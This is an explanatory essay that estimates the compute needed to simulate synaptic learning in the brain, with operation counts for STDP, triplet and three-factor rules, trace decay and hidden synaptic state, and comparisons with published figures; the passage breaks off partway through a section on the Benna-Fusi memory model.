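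Much of the evidence for STDP comes from slices of brain tissue in fluid. Experimenters typically used a calcium concentration of 2 to 3 millimolar because it makes recordings more stable, but the level in a living brain is about 1.3 millimolar. In *Synaptic plasticity rules with physiological calcium levels* (2020), Inglebert, Aljadeff and colleagues repeated the standard experiment in slices of hippocampus at several calcium levels. They paired single spikes 100 or 150 times, about once every three seconds, and compared the synapse's strength before and after.

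| Calcium (millimolar) | Strength after pairing, sending neuron first | Strength after pairing, receiving neuron first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124% | 68% |
| 1.8 | 73% | 71% |
| 1.3 | 100% (no significant change) | 106% (no significant change) |

The familiar rule appeared only at the unnaturally high level. At 1.8 millimolar, the upper limit of the natural range, both orders weakened the synapse, and at 1.3 neither had a significant effect. At 1.3 millimolar, repeating the pairings 10 times per second strengthened the synapse to 129% in one order and weakened it to 75% in the other, while bursts of three spikes in the receiving neuron restored only weakening.

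A simulation of the neocortex also suggests that most isolated pairs of spikes probably leave no lasting change. In *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, neurons at 1.2 millimolar calcium had to fire at least 30 spikes per second before their synapses strengthened, and at least 20 before they weakened. The brain's average is probably between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, though real neurons fire unevenly and may reach the higher rates in short bursts.

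These results still come from slices and a simulation. The clearest evidence from living animals concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (Bittner, Milstein and colleagues, 2017) describes recordings from inside 27 hippocampal neurons in mice running laps on a treadmill. All the neurons were silent until they had one or more plateau potentials, surges of voltage in the dendrites that last a few tenths of a second. These occurred naturally in seven neurons, and the researchers induced them in the other 20. Afterwards the neurons fired at particular locations on the track.

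The plateaus had strengthened inputs that were active several seconds earlier or later, most of which had played no part in making the neuron fire. Consistent with this, the faster a mouse ran during the lap with the plateau, the wider the stretch of track that excited the neuron afterwards. A rule that works over tens of milliseconds, as STDP does, would have produced much the same width at any speed. In slices, just five pairings of an input with a plateau roughly tripled the strength of the synapses when the two coincided. The effect remained significant when the input came nearly four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it.

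Bittner and colleagues named this behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (Milstein, Li and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it can weaken synapses as well as strengthen them. It also seems to apply to more than places. In 2026, *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reported similar events in mice learning a memory task with odors. When the researchers used light to induce these events in single neurons, the neurons began responding to odors they had not responded to before.

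Memories that look stable may still involve repeated changes. Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, followed 2,511 neurons in 10 mice for a week as the animals learned where to find rewards. Some place cells kept the same place field from day to day, but almost all of these cells showed signs of fresh plasticity each day. Their activity was weak at the start of a session and became strong and reliable only after a new plateau-like event. The researchers concluded that the hippocampus may preserve a memory mostly by making the same neurons more likely to relearn it. This weakens the inference that if a memory lasts for weeks, its synapses change only once every few weeks.

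The cortex appears to use other rules. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which William Wright and colleagues trained mice for two weeks to press a lever when they heard a tone. The researchers used fluorescent sensors to track the input to individual synapses and the output of the receiving neurons in the motor cortex. Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, strengthened when their input coincided with the neuron's spikes. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which extend toward the brain's surface, strengthened when nearby synapses were active at the same time. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones, according to the abstract in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2025).

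An estimate that assumes one rule for the whole brain is therefore probably too simple. The apical rule is also harder to compute with one record per sending neuron, because it depends on which synapses are next to each other. A simulator might keep a running total for each short stretch of dendrite, but it would still have to update that total whenever a spike arrived.

Most of these studies in living animals infer changes in synaptic strength from indirect signals such as calcium. *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo* (2025) introduced a method that measures synaptic strength from voltage in individual dendrites of awake mice. This method could eventually measure changes in strength directly during learning.

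### How often strengths change

In hippocampal recordings by Vaidya and colleagues, the longer-lasting place cells averaged 5.4 detected plateaus per session on the first day they appeared. The mice ran about 126 laps per session, divided between two reward locations. If the plateau count covers only the laps for one location, that is roughly one plateau every 12 laps. Laps took about 15 seconds in the experiments by Bittner and colleagues, so at that pace a plateau would occur about every three minutes.

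If every plateau changed all of a neuron's incoming synapses, and every neuron in the brain had plateaus this often, each synapse would change once every three minutes. At one incoming spike per second, that is one change for every 180 spikes. The table compares this rate with one change per spike and one change per hour, assuming 1e14 synapses and 10 FLOPs per change.

| How often each synapse changes | Changes per second | Learning cost (FLOP/s) | Learning overhead |
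|---|---|---|---|
| At every spike | 1e14 | 1e15 | 10 |
| Every three minutes | 6e11 | 6e12 | 0.06 |
| Every hour | 3e10 | 3e11 | 0.003 |

One change every three minutes is probably too high a rate for this kind of plasticity. Plateaus mainly affect inputs that were active within a few seconds of them, and only about 30% of the neurons that Vaidya and colleagues imaged were place cells for a given reward location. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, mice ran an average of about 23 laps before a silent neuron acquired a place field. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out changes that need no plateau, such as those in the motor cortex. Changes are also more frequent relative to spikes when the firing rate is lower. At 0.1 spikes per second, a synapse that changes every three minutes does so once every 18 spikes, and the overhead is 0.6.

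The rate also probably varies over time. Dolan reports that in the lever experiment, most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training. If 80% of the changes in a two-week course came in the first three days, the rate on those days would be almost four times the average. A machine that learned at the same pace as the mouse would need enough compute for those days, unless it could postpone some of the work.

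If lasting changes are this infrequent, making them probably takes much less compute than signaling, at least when neurons fire about once per second. But short-term plasticity and any flags that individual synapses have to keep may need a calculation at every spike. At 2 FLOPs per spike for each, they would together take 4e14 FLOP/s, about 70 times as much as the lasting changes in the three-minute case.

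## Counting the operations in a spike-timing update

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the standard example of a learning rule that needs a calculation at every spike. Modelers use it widely, though isolated pairs of spikes may have little lasting effect in a living brain. The rule is simple enough to count operation by operation, and its usual form takes about 6 FLOPs each time a spike passes through a synapse.

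### The pair rule

The rule comes from experiments in which researchers injected pulses of current into two connected neurons to make them fire at chosen times. Khacef, Klein and colleagues (2022) describe the two best-known studies in *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity*. In 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues reported that synapses between neurons from the neocortex strengthened when the sending neuron fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakened when it fired 10 milliseconds after. Nothing changed at intervals of 100 milliseconds. In 1998 Guoqiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that the two spikes had to fall within about 40 milliseconds of each other for the synapse to change. Experimenters typically repeat each pairing 50 to 100 times before measuring the synapse again, so they infer the effect of a single pair from the total change.

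Modelers describe these results with two exponential curves. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike:

- If Δt is positive, the synapse's strength rises by A₊ × exp(−Δt/τ₊).
- If Δt is negative, its strength falls by A₋ × exp(Δt/τ₋).

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the largest changes. The time constants τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the time between the spikes grows. Suppose A₊ is 1% of the synapse's maximum strength and τ₊ is 20 milliseconds. A sending spike 10 milliseconds before a receiving spike strengthens the synapse by 0.61% of its maximum strength, one 40 milliseconds before by 0.14%, and one 100 milliseconds before by 0.007%.

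Real neurons fire many times, so the rule must also specify which spikes form pairs. *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Linssen and colleagues, 2023) describes two common choices. A nearest-neighbor scheme pairs each spike only with the closest spikes of the other neuron, and an all-to-all scheme pairs it with all of that neuron's earlier spikes.

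### Replacing pairs with traces

*Bio-Inspired Autonomous Learning Algorithm With Application to Mobile Robot Obstacle Avoidance* points out that a program that followed the all-to-all scheme literally would need a great deal of compute. Two neurons that each fire once per second produce a million pairs of spikes in 1,000 seconds and 13 million in an hour.

Simulators avoid this by keeping a trace for each neuron, a number that jumps by 1 at each spike and then decays exponentially. Suppose the sending neuron fires at 0 and 30 milliseconds, the receiving neuron fires at 40, and the time constant is again 20 milliseconds. Adding up the pairs gives exp(−40/20) + exp(−10/20), or 0.135 + 0.607 = 0.742. The trace gives the same total without storing any spike times. It starts at 1, decays to 0.223 by 30 milliseconds, jumps to 1.223, and decays to 0.742 by 40 milliseconds. This works because the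 contributions of all earlier spikes shrink by the same factor over any interval, so a single number can store their sum.

Setting the trace to 1 at each spike, instead of adding 1, gives a nearest-neighbor scheme. The network may learn differently, but the number of operations is the same.

Each neuron needs one trace for its role as a sender, which decays with τ₊, and one for its role as a receiver, which decays with τ₋. If the two time constants are equal, one trace can serve for both. When a neuron fires, the program does the following:

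1. For each outgoing synapse, it multiplies the receiving neuron's trace by A₋, subtracts the result from the synapse's strength, and checks that the strength has not fallen below its minimum.
2. For each incoming synapse, it multiplies the sending neuron's trace by A₊, adds the result to the synapse's strength, and checks that the strength has not risen above its maximum.
3. It adds 1 to each of the neuron's own traces.

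Modelers still write the rule this way. *Plastic Arbor*, which describes a current simulator, uses the same two traces and caps synaptic strength.

### Counting the operations

Steps 1 and 2 each take three operations per synapse: a multiplication, an addition or subtraction, and a check against a limit. (A check is not strictly a FLOP, but it takes a processor about as long.) A neuron with 1,000 outgoing and 1,000 incoming synapses therefore needs about 6,000 operations each time it fires. Each firing sends 1,000 spikes through the outgoing synapses, so the rule takes about 6 FLOPs per spike.

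For a brain with 1e11 neurons and 1e14 synapses, firing once per second:

- Signaling at 1 FLOP per spike through synapse takes 1e14 FLOP/s.
- STDP at 6 FLOPs takes 6e14 FLOP/s.
- Together they take 7e14 FLOP/s, and the learning overhead is 6.

Across Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, STDP takes between 6e13 and 6e15 FLOP/s.

The update can take fewer than six FLOPs. A₊ and A₋ are the same for every synapse, so a program can make the traces jump by those amounts instead of by 1 and avoid multiplying at each synapse. *Multisensory Concept Learning Framework Based on Spiking Neural Networks* uses this form, where each update is a single addition. If synaptic strength has no limits, this takes 2 FLOPs per spike through a synapse.

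Other versions take more operations. In the form that *FSpiNN* (Putra and Shafique, 2020) treats as standard, the size of each change also depends on the synapse's current strength. Weakening is proportional to the current strength raised to some power, and strengthening is proportional to the remaining room for growth raised to the same power. If the power is 1, this takes three operations when the sending neuron fires and four when the receiving neuron fires, for a total of seven. Any other power requires a logarithm, a multiplication and an exponential in each update. If each logarithm or exponential takes ten operations, as Eugene Izhikevich assumed for exponentials in his neuron models, the total rises to about 50. Putra and Shafique set the power to 1 to avoid these extra operations.

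The count also assumes that receiving neurons fire as often as sending neurons. This should be roughly true for a whole brain, where nearly every neuron both sends and receives spikes, but it can be wrong for a particular network. If the receiving neurons fire a tenth as often, the rule takes 3.3 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, and if they fire ten times as often, it takes 33. In Putra and Shafique's image-recognition network, the receiving neurons fired much less often than the inputs. The researchers dropped all the updates triggered by sending neurons and kept only those triggered by receiving neurons. With 4,900 excitatory neurons, the network was still as accurate as the original at classifying handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. But they also changed the rule in other ways to make up for the missing updates, so this is only weak evidence that a brain model could do without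 half the updates.

Learning may also require more precise arithmetic than signaling. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough for transmitting a spike, which allows 256 levels of strength, spaced about 0.4% of the maximum apart. In the example above, a pair of spikes 40 milliseconds apart changes the strength by 0.14%, which ordinary rounding would always reduce to zero. The program could store strengths with more bits, or round at random so that about a third of such pairs change the strength by a full level. Either method adds some overhead that a simple count of FLOPs does not include.

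### Keeping the traces up to date

Traces decay continuously, and computing the decay takes negligible work only if the program does it efficiently. The example has 2e11 traces, two for each neuron.

The most direct way to decay the traces is to multiply each one by a constant slightly below 1 at every time step. With steps of 1 millisecond, this takes 2e14 FLOP/s, a third as much as the updates. That amount doesn't depend on how often neurons fire, so at 0.1 spikes per second, when the updates fall to 6e13 FLOP/s, decaying the traces takes more than three times as much as the updates.

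A program can instead calculate a trace's decay since the last spike only when an update uses the trace. But there are 2e14 updates per second. With ten operations for the exponential and one for the multiplication, calculating the decay for each update takes 2.2e15 FLOP/s, nearly four times as much as the updates themselves.

All traces with the same time constant shrink by the same factor, so the method that takes the least compute tracks this common factor and leaves the stored numbers unchanged. When a neuron fires, the program calculates the factor once and uses it for all of the neuron's synapses. The stored numbers would eventually grow too large, but rescaling them once a second prevents this and takes 2e11 FLOP/s. Decay takes 10 to 30 FLOPs each time a neuron fires, depending on how many exponentials the program computes. This comes to 1e12 to 3e12 FLOP/s, or at most 0.5% of the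 compute used for the updates.

| Method of decaying the traces | FLOP/s at 1 spike per second | FLOP/s at 0.1 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every trace each millisecond | 2e14 | 2e14 |
| Calculate an exponential at each update | 2.2e15 | 2.2e14 |
| Calculate a common factor each time a neuron fires | 1e12 to 3e12 | 3e11 to 5e11 |
| *For comparison: the STDP updates* | 6e14 | 6e13 |

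Simulators do not necessarily use the method with the fewest operations. Auryn, the simulator Zenke and Gerstner (2014) describe in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, by default decays the sending neurons' traces at every 0.1-millisecond time step. Processors can multiply long lists of numbers very quickly, and Zenke and Gerstner found that calculating exponentials on demand was worthwhile only at low firing rates.

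One of their test networks had 20,000 excitatory neurons and about 2e7 synapses that could learn, with an average firing rate of 3 spikes per second. At 6 FLOPs each time a spike passes through a synapse, the updates would take 3.6e8 FLOP/s. Decaying two traces per excitatory neuron at every time step would take another 4e8 FLOP/s. An estimate based on what a simulator executes can therefore be about twice as high as one based on the rule alone.

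### How the baseline changes the overhead

An STDP update takes 6 FLOPs however detailed the model of signaling is, because the rule uses only spike times. The overhead that learning adds to signaling therefore depends heavily on that detail, since 6 FLOPs is six times the compute of transmission modeled as a single addition, but only 6% of the 100 FLOPs that Carlsmith uses as his high figure for transmission.

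| Signaling model | Signaling cost (FLOP/s) | Overhead of STDP at 6e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP per spike through synapse | 1e14 | 6 |
| 10 FLOPs | 1e15 | 0.6 |
| Sarpeshkar's 41 FLOPs | 4.1e15 | 0.15 |
| 100 FLOPs | 1e16 | 0.06 |
| 1 FLOP, plus Izhikevich's model of when neurons fire | 1.4e15 | 0.43 |

In the last row, Izhikevich's model takes 1.3e15 FLOP/s, more than the additions and STDP together. If an estimate includes the model, STDP adds less than half to the total, even with the simplest possible synapse.

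Applying the overhead of 6 to a signaling cost of 1e16 FLOP/s would assign 6e16 FLOP/s to learning, or 600 FLOPs per spike through synapse, a hundred times the 6 FLOPs the rule uses. It is safer to carry over the 6 FLOPs and recalculate the overhead.

### Triplet rules

The pair rule fails to reproduce some experiments. At low firing rates, the order of the spikes determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. But Khacef and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Jesper Sjöström and colleagues in which synapses strengthened at high rates regardless of the order. Pfister and Gerstner's *Beyond Pair-Based STDP* proposed a rule that also responds to groups of three spikes, two from either the sending or the receiving neuron and one from the other.

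The triplet rule gives each neuron a second, slower pair of traces, which record whether it has been firing rapidly. When the receiving neuron fires, each incoming synapse strengthens by

(sending neuron's fast trace) × (A₂ + A₃ × receiving neuron's slow trace).

A₂ sets the effect of pairs, and A₃ sets the effect of triplets. The rule for weakening has the same form with the two neurons swapped.

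If a program evaluates the whole expression at every synapse, the extra multiplication and addition raise each update from three operations to five, or 10 FLOPs per spike through synapse. However, everything in the second pair of parentheses depends only on the neuron that has just fired, so it is the same for all 1,000 synapses being updated. The program can calculate it once and use it in place of A₊ in the pair rule, which keeps the count at each synapse at 6 FLOPs. The additional traces roughly double the compute for decay, which remains very small if the program uses common factors. A rule can therefore be considerably more realistic without taking much more compute, if the added detail is calculated per neuron rather than per synapse.

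Other refinements use the receiving neuron's voltage. Khacef and colleagues cite experiments that held this voltage fixed while the sending neuron fired. A voltage slightly above rest weakened the synapse and a higher one strengthened it, even though the receiving neuron did not spike. A rule based on voltage may need several updates during each period of high voltage instead of one at each spike. If the voltage stayed high for 5 milliseconds around each receiving spike and the program updated the synapses every millisecond, the count would rise from 6 to 18 FLOPs per spike through synapse. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues note that rules using only spike times are generally more efficient than those that depend on the whole history of a variable such as voltage.

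### Three-factor rules

Three-factor rules combine the activity of the two neurons with a third signal, such as reward, punishment or novelty. As with Marblestone's flags, spikes change a synapse's eligibility trace, and the synapse's strength changes only if the third signal arrives before the trace fades.

An eligibility trace depends on the activity of both neurons, so each synapse needs its own. The brain in the example would need 1e14 of them, compared with 2e11 traces for the pair rule. How much compute they take depends again on the method of decay:

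- **Common factor.** If all eligibility traces decay at the same rate, a program can use the same shortcut as before. Each update then takes a multiplication and an addition, or 4 FLOPs per spike through synapse. Applying a reward takes 3 more operations at each synapse: a multiplication, an addition and a check against the limits. With one reward signal per second the rule takes 7e14 FLOP/s, only slightly more than ordinary STDP.
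- **Separate exponentials.** If the program calculates each synapse's decay separately, every update and every reward takes 11 more operations. The total rises to 40 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 4e15 FLOP/s.
- **Millisecond steps.** If the program multiplies every eligibility trace by a constant each millisecond, decay alone takes 1e17 FLOP/s.

The common factor works only if synapses share a decay rate and the trace decays exponentially. The compute required also depends on how often the program applies the third signal. Applying a reward that arrives once per second takes 3e14 FLOP/s, but applying a continuously varying dopamine level to every synapse every 10 milliseconds would take 3e16 FLOP/s. The program could instead store the signal's recent history and apply it when the next spike arrives, as Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues describe, but this would need more memory. They add that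 dopamine spreads through tissue and affects several nearby synapses, so a model may also have to track synapses' locations.

The table compares the rules for 1e14 synapses at one spike per second. It leaves out the decay of the neurons' own traces, which takes 1e12 to 6e12 FLOP/s with common factors.

| Rule | FLOPs per spike through synapse | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Pair rule, one addition per update | 2 | 2e14 |
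| Pair rule with scaling and limits | 6 | 6e14 |
| Pair rule that depends on current strength, power of 1 | 7 | 7e14 |
| The same with any other power | About 50 | 5e15 |
| Triplet rule, shared terms calculated once | 6 | 6e14 |
| Triplet rule, everything calculated at each synapse | 10 | 1e15 |
| Three-factor rule, common decay factor, one reward per second | 7 | 7e14 |
| Three-factor rule, separate exponentials, one reward per second | 40 | 4e15 |

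### Comparing the count with published figures

Chris Eliasmith builds large brain simulations at the University of Waterloo, including SPAUN, which has about 6.5 million model neurons. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), he says he often uses a three-factor rule that multiplies the activity of the two neurons by an error signal. Each update takes about three to five operations per synapse ("a couple of products, and then a weight ..."), and he adds that the total depends on how often the updates happen. Two updates per spike through synapse would bring this to 6 to 10 FLOPs, in line with the counts above. One update per millisecond, his typical simulation time step, would take 3e17 to 5e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses.

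Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving also lists 3 to 5 FLOPs per update for rules of this family, with a question mark. That figure comes from Eliasmith, so the two sources are not independent.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, expects "a small number of FLOPs per spike through synapse" to be enough for synaptic plasticity. He thinks the plasticity rules are conceptually simple, though difficult to get exactly right. His rough estimate for the human cortex is 1e13 FLOP/s, from 1e10 neurons with 1,000 connections each that fire once per second. This allows 1 FLOP per spike through synapse and nothing extra for learning. If his "small number" were 6, learning would add 6e13 FLOP/s, for a total of 7e13 FLOP/s.

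Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure of at least 10 FLOPs per spike is somewhat higher than the count for basic STDP. He states it as an assumption rather than adding up individual operations, and he describes synaptic learning as sophisticated and working over multiple spikes. Ten FLOPs would be enough for the triplet rule, even if the program evaluated every term at every synapse, but not for a three-factor rule with separate exponentials.

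Jacob Cannell compares a spike at a synapse to three steps in an artificial network: reading a weight from memory, doing a low-precision multiply-accumulate, and writing the weight back. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as 2 FLOPs. Reading and writing the weight count as 0. Cannell does not give a separate number of FLOPs for calculating the new weight. If that took another multiply-accumulate, learning would add 2 FLOPs to the 2 for signaling, an overhead of 1 learning FLOP per signaling FLOP.

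| Source of the figure | Learning figure | FLOP/s for 1e14 spikes through synapses per second |
|---|---|---|
| Eliasmith | 3 to 5 operations per update | 6e14 to 1e15 with two updates per spike |
| Zador | "A small number" of FLOPs per spike | 1e14 to 1e15 if this means 1 to 10 |
| Sarpeshkar | At least 10 FLOPs per spike | At least 1e15 |
| Cannell | One weight written per spike, with no FLOP count | 2e14 if the update is one multiply-accumulate |

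Apart from Sarpeshkar's, which has no upper limit, these figures all fall between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s. Their agreement is good evidence that simple plasticity rules take little arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about the brain, because most of these people had similar rules in mind. If real synapses do something more complicated, all the figures could be too low.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in this calculation come from getting the number of updates wrong. The correct answer for the example is 6e14 FLOP/s.

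| Error | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Counting only updates triggered by the sending neuron | 3e14 |
| Calculating an exponential for every update | 2.8e15 |
| Giving each synapse its own two traces and decaying them every millisecond | 2e17 |
| Charging 3 FLOPs for every pair of spikes over 1,000 seconds | 3e17 |

The easiest error is to leave out the updates triggered by receiving neurons, because the operations are counted per spike arriving from the sending neuron. A simulator's code can also be misleading. Zenke and Gerstner explain that NEST, another widely used simulator, changes a synapse's strength only when a sending spike arrives. But NEST also stores the receiving neuron's recent spikes and, when the sending spike arrives, applies all the updates they should have caused. This halves the number of visits to the synapse without halving the arithmetic.

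Counting every pair of spikes makes the result depend on the length of the simulation, which is a sign that the count is wrong. Counting only pairs close enough in time to affect the synapse avoids this, and such pairs are few at low firing rates. If each neuron fires once per second at random, a sending spike has an average of 0.2 receiving spikes within 100 milliseconds on either side. At 100 spikes per second, it has 20. The number of pairs per second grows with the square of the firing rate, while the number of trace updates grows in proportion to the rate.

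An estimator can also confuse operations per update with operations per spike through a synapse. Eliasmith's three to five operations are for one update, while Sarpeshkar's 10 are for one spike. If Sarpeshkar's figure already covers the receiving neuron's share, doubling it to allow for two updates would count that share twice.

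## Charging for synaptic state that changes between spikes

Spike-timing rules take little compute because their traces decay predictably, so a simulator needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Real synapses also contain proteins and other molecules that react with each other constantly. Some of these may form a hidden synaptic state, which affects how the synapse will change later but not its present strength. If the variables in this state matter to learning and keep interacting between spikes, a simulator may have to keep updating them, and the compute needed for learning then depends on the number of updates per second instead of the firing rate.

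Carlsmith sees this switch from counting spikes to counting time steps as the most salient way to arrive at a high estimate. Neurons fire so rarely that updating every synapse even 100 times a second means 100 to 1,000 times as many updates as updating only when spikes arrive.

### Davidad's estimate and Byrnes's

Davidad thinks an estimate that includes learning should allow about 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second. He guesses that each small compartment of a neuron contains around ten variables that change about 100 times a second, which gives 1,000 if each update of a variable takes one FLOP. He contrasts this with a guess of about 1, which is also what Byrnes's estimate comes to. For 1e14 synapses:

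- Byrnes's 1 FLOP per synapse per second gives 1e14 FLOP/s, about what one V100 graphics processor can do.
- Davidad's 1,000 gives 1e17 FLOP/s, or about a thousand V100s.

If signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s, davidad's figure implies a learning overhead of about 1,000. If signaling also includes Izhikevich's model of when neurons fire, the overhead is about 70.

Davidad points out that STDP seems to involve complex timing on a scale of about ten milliseconds. He also thinks the chemistry inside the cell may control several properties of each compartment besides synaptic strength. People often dismiss this chemistry as too slow to affect the brain's immediate response to sights and sounds, but Davidad replies that learning does not have to be that fast.

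This is a good reason not to ignore the chemistry, but it does not show that a simulator must update it 100 times a second. A process too slow to affect an immediate response may also be slow enough to update rarely. Some synaptic processes are fast. *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity* (2026) notes that short-term plasticity and STDP, for example, change on timescales that overlap with the neurons' own computation. But a simple model of STDP takes about 6 FLOPs per spike, so a fast process does not necessarily take much compute to simulate. Davidad's figure also requires many fast variables that interact in complicated ways, which he offers as a guess.

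Byrnes reaches his low figure partly by distinguishing between simulating neurons and running the algorithm that the neurons carry out. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* compares this to a laptop that can either multiply two numbers directly or simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly more work. Similarly, perfectly emulating the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz, required a 3-gigahertz computer, but imperfect emulators ran the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes would lower the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 for this difference, though he says he is not justifying the number. This is one reason he considers 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

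If the same hundredfold reduction applied to davidad's 1,000 FLOPs, it would leave 10 per synapse per second, or 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. However, the programmers who wrote the fast emulators knew what the console was supposed to do. Nobody knows what a synapse is supposed to do, so nobody can yet say which of its details a program could skip.

Carlsmith does not think ignorance about learning is itself a reason for a higher estimate. He says he could accept a higher estimate if someone showed that simple learning rules fail in some important way and that a more complex, biologically plausible model solves the problem.

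### How coupling changes the count

One FLOP per variable per update is enough only if the variables don't affect each other, since each can then decay with one multiplication. If they interact, the count rises quickly. The table below shows this for ten variables at each of 1e14 synapses, updated 100 times a second.

| How the variables interact | FLOPs per update | FLOPs per synapse per second | FLOP/s for the brain |
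|---|---|---|---|
| They do not | 10 | 1,000 | 1e17 |
| Each affects its neighbors in a chain | 46 | 4,600 | 4.6e17 |
| Each affects all the others | 190 | 19,000 | 1.9e18 |
| The same, with a limit on how strongly each variable can respond | 290 | 29,000 | 2.9e18 |
| Each pair of variables also has a joint effect on every variable | About 1,300 | 130,000 | 1.3e19 |

In a chain, each variable's new value is a weighted sum of its own value and its two neighbors' values, which takes three multiplications and two additions. The variables at the ends have only one neighbor, so they take three operations each. If every variable affects every other, each new value is a weighted sum of all ten values and takes 19 operations. The fourth row allows another 10 FLOPs per variable for a curve that levels off.

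Davidad describes his ten variables as interacting in "importantly nonlinear ways", which fits the last two rows better than the first. His 1,000 FLOPs may therefore be too low for the system he has in mind. But each molecule in a cell reacts with only some of the others, so the real count would probably be well below the count for a system in which every variable affects all the others.

The figures in the last column also depend on the number of compartments. If each synapse has its own compartment, there are 1e14 sets of variables. If ten neighboring synapses share one, there are 1e13, and every figure falls by a factor of ten.

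### Marblestone's limit on complexity

Marblestone thinks thousands of FLOPs per spike through synapse would be very strange. Whether davidad's estimate conflicts with this depends on the firing rate, because it is in FLOPs per second. It works out to 1,000 FLOPs per spike at one spike per second, just below what Marblestone finds strange, and 10,000 at 0.1 spikes per second, well above it.

Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that how strongly a synapse affects the receiving neuron might depend on the synapse's recent spikes, the concentrations of different ions, the chemicals around it and the time since a spike traveled back through the dendrite. He imagines something like a machine with dozens of possible states. A program could look up the machine's next state in a table, which takes almost no arithmetic. A synapse with ten variables would be much more complicated, since even if each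 variable could only be on or off, there would be 1,024 possible combinations.

Marblestone's best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs each time a spike passes through a synapse, or 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s if this happens 1e14 times per second. One of his reasons for not going higher is that the mechanisms inside a synapse are noisy. Noise is a good reason to doubt that a synapse does precise arithmetic, but a weaker reason to doubt that it needs frequent updates, because a noisy variable can still change 100 times a second. Marblestone also warns that neuroscientists cannot yet observe molecules in working synapses well enough to rule out more complicated logic.

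### Why a synapse might need hidden variables

The best-developed argument for hidden variables comes from a tradeoff in memory. The more a synapse changes with each experience, the more strongly it records that experience, but the sooner later experiences overwrite it. In 2005, Stefano Fusi and colleagues proposed a partial solution, the cascade model, in which a synapse is either weak or strong and also has a series of hidden states that make it progressively harder to change. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains that memories in this model fade much more slowly than in a simple two-state synapse.

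Benna and Fusi (2015; journal version 2016), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, proposed a model in which memories last far longer still. They treat a memory as a random pattern of increases and decreases across N synapses, and imagine an observer who can see every synapse's strength and compare these strengths with the original pattern. The memory lasts until the match is no stronger than the noise from all the other memories.

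In both models, the ratio of signal to noise starts at roughly the square root of N, which is 1e7 for 1e14 synapses. The models differ in how fast the ratio falls as t, the number of memories stored since, increases:

- In the cascade model it falls as 1/t, so it reaches 1 after about 1e7 more memories.
- In the Benna-Fusi model it falls as 1/√t, so it reaches 1 after about 1e14.

Correcting for some slowly growing terms makes the gain a little smaller, and Benna and Fusi describe it as a factor of almost 1e7.

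Memories cannot fade much more slowly than 1/√t, because every old memory adds noise. The total noise depends on the sum of the squares of each memory's remaining strength. If memories fade as 1/√t, the squares fall as 1/t, and their sum after 1e14 memories is only about 33. If memories faded as 1 over the fourth root of t, the sum would be about 2e7, and synaptic strengths would have to vary over an enormous range.

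#### The chain of variables

To make memories fade at this rate, Benna and Fusi use a chain of variables, which they compare to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to this beaker, and weakening it removes some. The levels then slowly even out across the beakers. Later beakers are larger and have narrower tubes, so their levels change more slowly and keep a record of older changes.

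If u₁ is the level in the first beaker, u₂ the level in the second, and so on, each level between the two ends follows this equation:

Cₖ × (rate of change of uₖ) = gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ × (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

Cₖ is the size of beaker k, and gₖ is the width of the tube between it and the next beaker. The first beaker also receives the changes from learning, and the last one slowly leaks. From one beaker to the next, the size doubles and the tube width halves, so each variable changes about a quarter as fast as the one before it.

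A short chain can therefore cover a very long time. With m variables, the longest timescale is about 2^(2m+1) time units. Thirteen variables are enough for 80 years if the unit is one minute, and 19 are enough if it is ten milliseconds.

The chain's fast and slow variables have to affect each other. Benna and Fusi found that without these interactions, memory lifetime grows at best with the square root of N. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) also says that the interactions matter much more in this model than in earlier ones. An estimator who includes the chain should not treat its variables as independent to save compute.

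#### How much this supports hidden state

The model fits some observations. A synapse that has strengthened many times in a row becomes harder to weaken, which makes sense if liquid has built up in the later beakers. The model also reproduces the finding that memories last longer when repetitions are neither too close together nor too far apart.

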